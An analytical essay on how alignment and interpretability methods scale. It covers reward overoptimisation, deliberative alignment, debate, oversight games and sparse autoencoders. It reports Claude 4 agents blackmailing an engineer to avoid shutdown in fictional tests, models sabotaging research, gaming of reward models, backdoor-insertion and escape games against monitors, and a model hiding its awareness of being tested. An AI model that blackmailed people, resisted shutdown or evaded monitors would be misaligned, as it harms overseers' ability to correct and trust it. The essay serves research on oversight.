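In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage it does to optimise a policy too far against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the large model. Its score, which they called the gold reward, was the ground truth by definition.

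They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *K* averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the new policy is to give its answers than the old one was. Their formulas use its square root, *d*. For best-of-*n* sampling, *K* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4. The gold reward followed one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

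$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. With best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and returns to zero at *d* = 10. Halving β to 0.05 moves the peak to *d* = 10 and doubles its height to 5. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because reaching *d* = 5 with best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt.

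Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. The formula still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000, which raises *d* to about 3.2. The test extended the curve only modestly, but it checked a prediction made in advance.

Larger reward models did better. In the best-of-*n* experiments, α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α at every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. The peak there is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so a small drop in β moves it a long way. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5. A developer who spends extra compute only on optimising the policy therefore eventually makes it worse, but spending some of that compute on a larger reward model delays that point.

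As with pretraining, compute could not fully replace data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher gold reward.

A developer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. If the developer does this *k* times over the same total distance, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula gains a term of β*d* log *k*. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it can't hold for unlimited *k*.

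The study tests whether RLHF still works as models become more capable only in a small experiment, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same *K*, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly encouraging, but neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for models that are.

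### What later work found

Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, and Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted it well. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve remains unsettled. The measure of quality was also weaker, because it was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, and GPT-4's verdict is itself a proxy.

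Gao's group had found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the problem as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve with the help of pairwise comparisons, and prove that the gain in true reward can be at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and σ is the spread of true rewards. The share *p* of all possible answers that suit a given prompt represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Whichever of *K* and log(*pM*) is smaller limits the gain. A developer who keeps *K* below log(*pM*) wastes some of the data, and one who goes beyond it risks over-optimising. The best *K* therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

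To test the dependence on *M*, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers to prompts it had not seen in training. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* did almost as well (99.0%), but the square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels made the fit slightly looser, but the pattern stayed.

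Under this law, human-feedback training passes the scaling test because the peak keeps rising with more data, but it rises extremely slowly. If *p* is close to 1, doubling the attainable gain requires raising *M* to roughly its fourth power, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion. Improving the reward model or collecting new comparisons from the improved policy looks more promising than collecting many more comparisons of the same kind.

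Neither Gao's experiments nor Aouad's used human judges, so they don't measure the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A larger reward model would only have predicted the human judges' mistaken approval more accurately.

### Reasoning over a written policy

In ordinary RLHF, a model learns a company's written rules only from the labels that people or other models produce by following them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and trains it to think about them before answering. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models.

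The developers first train a model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then give it prompts together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and collect its reasoning and answers. A judge model with access to the policy filters out the poor ones. The developers delete the policy from the remaining prompts and train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that the judge model scores highly. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

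OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the combination of resisting jailbreaks and rarely refusing harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. Measuring both makes sense because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on jailbreak resistance. But these models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

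OpenAI's paper on the method argues that it should scale better than RLHF because it doesn't need people to label answers, and labeling gets harder as models improve. This is a reason to expect the method to keep working as models become more capable, but the experiments that vary compute only test whether a given model behaves better when it thinks for longer.

Deliberative alignment seems to improve with more inference compute, up to a point. Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* summarises the result for o1 as "somewhat better" with more inference on a logarithmic scale, which means that each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. A follow-up study at OpenAI, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), found stronger effects when o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer while under attack, with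 no training on the attacks. In many cases, the share of attempts in which the attack succeeded fell towards zero as compute grew, though there were important exceptions.

Other researchers have since found conditions on this result:

- Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw similar gains in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. If an attacker could get at the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust.
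- *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute helped most when the model was already fairly robust, for example because developers had trained it on attacks. Model size did not explain the difference.
- Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. On safety tests, according to their summary on the Alignment Forum, most models were stable as reasoning got longer, but some got worse.

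Visible reasoning might reverse the trend because longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. Suppose every thousand tokens of reasoning has an independent 2% chance of containing harmful text. A model that reasons for 1,000 tokens would produce harmful text 2% of the time, while one that reasons for 20,000 would do so about 33% of the time, even if its final answers were much safer.

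Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that extra thinking would only help a badly aligned AI do the wrong thing, though he thinks deliberative alignment is an excellent way to stop a well-meaning AI from making mistakes within a fixed set of rules. The attack curves can't settle this, because a refusal looks the same whether a model shares the purpose of the rule or has merely looked it up. He also notes that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were mostly designed for models that don't deliberate. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model, so some of the remaining problems may predate the safety training.

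### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis for Claude. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including in science fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

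Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three dilemmas, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
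| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the reasons for the right action helped much more than showing the action itself thousands of times, which helped surprisingly little. The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though in the advice data the user has to decide what to do and the AI has no tools. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

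The more important difference appeared in an automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues that covers a broader range of misconduct than the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

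A developer who plotted only the test score against the amount of training data would therefore have seen misbehaviour fall from 22% to 1%, even though the wider problem stayed much the same. Training had over-optimised for the test, just as it can over-optimise for a reward model. Kutasov and colleagues could detect this because they had kept a second measure out of training.

Another experiment trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of similar training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Larger collections tended to give better results, but the smaller ones also had slightly different contents, so size may not explain all of the difference. The researchers expect further gains from more text.

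These results are good evidence that some alignment training carries over to new situations, although Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that it often generalises poorly. They are much weaker evidence about scaling. The experiments varied the amount of training text, testing only a few amounts, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods perform as models become more capable. A better idea of what to teach made the biggest difference. That is in tension with the bitter lesson, though a model did most of the work of writing the lessons.

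### Judges weaker than the models they judge

All of these methods rely on a judge that can recognise good behaviour, whether that judge is a person, a reward model or another language model. Scalable oversight is the study of what to do when the judge is less capable than the model it judges.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides who won. They hoped the judge could follow an objection it could not have found itself. For example, nobody can check a 100,000-line program in an afternoon, but if one debater says that line 4,812 deletes the customer's records, the judge only has to read a few lines. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were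 random and 89% of the time when two competing programs chose them.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in 2024, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for language-model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which must hold if debate is to keep working as models become more capable. But the questions had known answers, and the judges' main handicap was missing information. Debate might help less when a judge has all the information but can't follow the reasoning.

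Weak-to-strong generalisation does without the argument and trains the strong model on a weak model's labels, mistakes included. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future system that knows more than they do. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

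Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model is right 90% of the time when trained on true labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. Training on the weak labels has then recovered half of the gap. OpenAI's researchers recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Adding a term to the loss that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the weak labels raised the share to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment.

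*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mainly theoretical study, finds that the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit the strong model's performance, and that too much training makes the strong model copy the weak model's errors. Researchers could detect this in the original experiments because they had the true labels. If a model knew more than any person, nobody would have those labels, so nobody could calculate the share of the performance gap recovered.

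### Does oversight keep up?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how both sides of the contest change with capability. They set up games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Many language models played both roles, and each got an Elo rating for each role. With ratings *E*, the chance that the Guard wins is

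$$\Pr(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{Houdini}}-E_{\text{Guard}})/400}}$$

They then plotted these ratings against general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected each line to be flat for models too weak to play, then rise steadily, then flatten once models played perfectly. The success of oversight depends on which side's line rises faster.

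| Game | The Guard has to | As general ability rises | Guard's success, 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Guards improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
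| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 9.4% |

A 400-point lead in general ability means that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though it is by far the highest in the last column. The slopes for debate are more encouraging, because better judges won more often while better debaters did not. This pattern appeared on three of the four datasets, but on the fourth neither side improved much.

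In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no better at escaping notice than those of less capable Houdinis, so the steep slope is weaker evidence of growing skill at deception than it appears. McAleer and Brown disagree over whether a weaker model can monitor a stronger one. Detection improved faster than deception in Mafia but not in Backdoor Code, so the answer probably depends on the task.

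The success rates in the table already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose both sides' ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a Guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time in one step. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers the overall success rate to about 6%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time. But if the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together. Nested oversight can therefore help only if the overseer already has an advantage at equal ability.

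These percentages do not estimate the chance of controlling a future AI. The researchers prompted the models to be deceptive, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and another language model decided who had won each wargame. Acting out an escape in a story is also very different from carrying one out. Still, this is one of the few designs that measure the overseer and the overseen on the same scale, which is necessary for testing whether a method keeps up with capability.

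### What each experiment measured

The experiments with the clearest compute or data curves mostly used models of similar capability, while the oversight experiments varied capability but not how much compute each judge could use. Researchers would have to vary both at once to find out whether extra compute can offset a growing capability gap. None of the experiments tested whether alignment problems shrink without any special method.

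| Method | Vertical axis | Ground truth | Meaning of scaling tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Gold reward | Yes, a larger reward model by construction | Improves with a larger reward model and more comparisons; two policy sizes tested |
| Deliberative alignment and longer reasoning | Refusals, or the share of attacks that succeed | Partly, since a written policy still needs a judge | Improves with inference compute |
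| Training on reasons and advice | Misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas | For actions in the test, but not for behaviour elsewhere | Improves with more training text |
| Debate | Judge's accuracy | Yes, questions with known answers | Keeps up with stronger debaters |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Share of the performance gap recovered | Yes, withheld from the strong model in training | Keeps up with a stronger student |
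| Oversight games | Elo ratings and win rates | Yes, except in Wargames | Keeps up with a stronger opponent |

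## What did the scaling curves of sparse autoencoders leave out?

Sparse autoencoders are an interpretability tool meant to turn a network's internal activity into a list of concepts people can read. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI published smooth scaling curves for them. Within a year, researchers who tried them on practical tasks found that simpler methods often worked better.

### A dictionary for internal activity

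As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation is often hard to interpret because it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than activations, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many activations, and the directions overlap slightly.

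A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It has a large dictionary of features, each with a direction **d** of length 1, and it approximates the activations **x** as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i = \max(0,\ \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here *f*ᵢ is how active feature *i* is, and training sets **b**, **d**, **e** and *c*. The loss is

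$$l = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Neither term requires labeled data.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), **b** is zero and λ is 0.1. The dictionary has a feature for bridges with direction (1, 0), one for San Francisco with direction (0, 1), and one for the Golden Gate Bridge with direction (0.6, 0.8).

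| Active features | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges at 3, San Francisco at 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Golden Gate Bridge at 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Golden Gate Bridge at 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Using the specific feature alone gives a lower loss than combining the two general ones. The penalty also pushes the feature's activation slightly below its true value, a known flaw called shrinkage. More importantly, adding the Golden Gate feature to the dictionary lowers the loss whether or not the network represents the bridge as a single concept, so a falling loss is weak evidence that the network itself uses the features in the dictionary.

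### The curves of 2024

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. When they divided the compute well between more features and longer training, the loss fell roughly as a power law of compute. They used the trends to choose settings for larger runs, and the larger autoencoders reached lower losses, as predicted.

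Many features were easy to understand. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set a feature for insecure code to five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a program with a memory bug that it otherwise avoided.

Some features in the dictionaries never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. These dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, so a 32-fold increase in size gave only about 11 times as many live features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did.

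At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fixed some of these problems. Their autoencoder keeps only the *k* most active features and sets the rest to zero, which removes the need for a penalty and so avoids shrinkage. Together with other changes, this let them train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 with only 7% of them dead. They fitted a law for the reconstruction error, scaled so that always predicting the average activations gives an error of 1. With 32 active features, it comes to about

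$$L(n) = 0.20 + \frac{1.49}{n^{0.163}}$$

where *n* is the number of features. The predicted error falls from 0.42 with 131,000 features to 0.30 with 16 million, but it can't go below 0.20 however large the dictionary gets. Allowing more active features lowers this floor and makes the curve steeper.

They also found that, with the number of active features held constant, autoencoders needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error on larger language models. For the larger models, the error also fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

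### A score of 98% or 10%

Neither group thought reconstruction was the goal. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they could study the loss scientifically without knowing whether it captured what they cared about. Gao and colleagues noted that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time if it had a separate feature for every possible set of activations, but such a dictionary would explain nothing.

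The OpenAI group therefore also measured other properties, including whether the features matched known concepts and whether simple descriptions predicted when they would activate. Larger dictionaries generally did better. Allowing more active features improved some measures and worsened others, so no single setting was best.

Another test replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked how well the model still predicted text. A common score compares the harm to the model's predictions with the harm from setting all the activations to zero. By that measure, the 16-million-feature autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the performance. But zeroing a layer harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much training compute a model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with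 the reconstruction, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that most papers used a linear scale to report how much inserting an autoencoder degraded a model, which made the damage look small. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying how features work together requires inserting autoencoders at several layers.

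### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

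They were most interested in unfamiliar requests, such as jailbreaks unlike any in the training examples. A probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training data, whereas a feature that represented harmful intent should still work when the wording changed.

The result was the opposite. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector with a single feature couldn't fit its own training examples. A detector with about 20 features fit them and handled similar requests well, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

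The researchers also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. It did worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Reconstruction error is a poor measure of this problem. If a direction accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, leaving it out adds only 0.001 to OpenAI's scaled error, even if that direction is what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

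OpenAI's study had found that features matched known concepts better as dictionaries grew, but it had compared single features with single activations. DeepMind's probe was a much stronger baseline because it could use all the activations at once, and it was still simple to train.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea more broadly, on 113 classification datasets. They included conditions that might favor autoencoder features, such as scarce examples, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. The features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. A post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that newer autoencoders had lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity but were not reliably better for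 these tasks. This is the most direct evidence that improving reconstruction, which the scaling curves plotted, had stopped making autoencoders more useful.

### Steering a model

In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford released AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of detecting concepts and steering a model toward them. Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. The researchers tested Google's 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and took 500 concepts for each setting from descriptions of autoencoder features. This choice should, if anything, have favoured the autoencoders.

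Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores 0. Detection was scored on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

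| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Asking the model to include a concept worked about five times as well as steering with a feature. Features did steer better than linear probes, so a method that detects concepts well won't necessarily steer well.

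Part of the problem was choosing the right feature. When the researchers chose it using labelled examples instead of its description, detection rose above 0.9 but steering didn't improve. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues found that the features that respond to a concept are often different from those that make a model write about it. Choosing features of the second kind improved steering two- to threefold, making them competitive with some methods that need labelled examples. AxBench's low score therefore reflected a common way of using autoencoders rather than the limit of what they could do. The benchmark also used only one dictionary size, so it can't show how steering changes with scale.

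### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

A linear probe can only detect a concept that a researcher has already thought of. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts, and that the studies with negative results had tested them on known ones. For example, someone with thousands of headlines and their click rates could use an autoencoder's features to find out which properties of a headline attract readers, without guessing them first.

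Templeton and colleagues had made a similar case. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it answered that it had. Among the active features, they noticed one for internal conflict, which they would not have thought to look for. Strengthening it made Claude answer that it still remembered the word. They also built directions from the few examples they had used to find features, but these directions were hard to interpret and usually failed to steer the model. The two results are compatible because AxBench gave its simple methods dozens of labelled examples per concept. Features may be most useful when labels are scarce.

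DeepMind's own experience also supports this defence. The autoencoder's features revealed accidental patterns in the team's training data, which the team then removed. Removing them probably improved the rival probe, which might otherwise have learned them. The team thought it could have found the patterns without an autoencoder, given more time.

Anthropic tested discovery more directly by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. But searching the data by meaning was a strong alternative to searching it by autoencoder feature. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that simple methods could match autoencoders at revealing accidental patterns and bad data. I think discovery is still the best argument for autoencoders, although their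 advantage looks smaller than it did in 2024.

### Were the features in the network?

Readable features can also appear in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It cites work in which autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. A fair test would therefore run the same method on a trained network and a random one, and count only the difference between the results.

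Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions the reason for using autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He retrained an old vision network with ordinary design improvements but the same size and data. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained one. Preliminary checks of a language model with 32 billion parameters suggested that about 90% of its neurons, with positive and negative activity counted separately, have one main function. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had put the interpretable share at 1.7% by its most generous measure.

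As Cammarata says, these percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and on the weakest activation researchers include. Calling the essay a working hypothesis seems right. But if he is correct, autoencoders were solving a problem that mostly didn't exist, and the loss could have kept falling smoothly anyway.

### From features to sentences

In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its new approach as working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now preferred work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months.

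One reason is that supervising models by reading what they write may become harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers therefore need ways to notice problems that training has missed. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, though the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

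One of these tools is a kind of autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary sentences. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them to make the reconstruction accurate.

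Reconstruction is again a proxy, and it can fail in a new way. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which "blue teapot" meant that the user was a nurse. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the description was misleading, because the reward doesn't require the description to be true. In practice, most of the descriptions seemed plausible, and the researchers checked important ones with independent methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

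This study went further than the 2024 ones in measuring usefulness. On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training continued, for example about a user's occupation when the text only hinted at it. Training steps use compute, so this is a short scaling curve on something closer to what people want. In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the right answer was known. Agents with the tool did better than those with other methods, sometimes even when they had no access to the model's training data. But this test compares tools, and doesn't show how detection improves as developers use more compute on one of them.

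There is also some evidence on how other text tools scale. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about activations and found that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved performance on practical tasks. Vincent Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained a system that compresses activations into a few concepts and then uses those concepts to answer questions about the activations. They report that more data made the concepts more readable and the system better at tasks such as detecting jailbreaks. These are the right kinds of measurement, but the tests are narrow and don't show whether the tools keep working on much more capable models.

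Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool that reads out the concepts a model is using at a given layer. It estimates how small changes in activations affect what the model does later, then averages this over many examples. A new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This better method of averaging, rather than scale, made the tool more reliable at finding the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For instance, if someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good tool should find "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". Finding such a step is a better target than reconstruction because the correct step is known.

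### What a proxy curve can forecast

The 2024 curves plotted loss and correctly predicted that it would fall as dictionaries grew. They also helped researchers choose the number of features, the length of training and the learning rate. They could not predict whether the missing part of the reconstruction would matter, or whether a simple probe would do the same job better.

Extending a curve from the proxy to the real goal requires measuring both at several sizes and checking that they still improve together. Even then, the rate of improvement and the strength of the alternatives matter. Suppose a detector built from features is wrong 12%, 10% and 8.3% of the time as its dictionary grows tenfold at each step, while a simple probe is wrong 2% of the time. The detector's error rate falls predictably, by about a sixth at each step, but at that rate it would need a dictionary almost 70 million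 times larger than the biggest one tested to match the probe.

Researchers could have looked for this problem before training their largest autoencoders, because they already had smaller ones and a linear probe needs very little compute. By the scaling test, the 2024 curves were a reason to back sparse autoencoders, but comparing autoencoders of those sizes with probes would have been a better basis for the decision.
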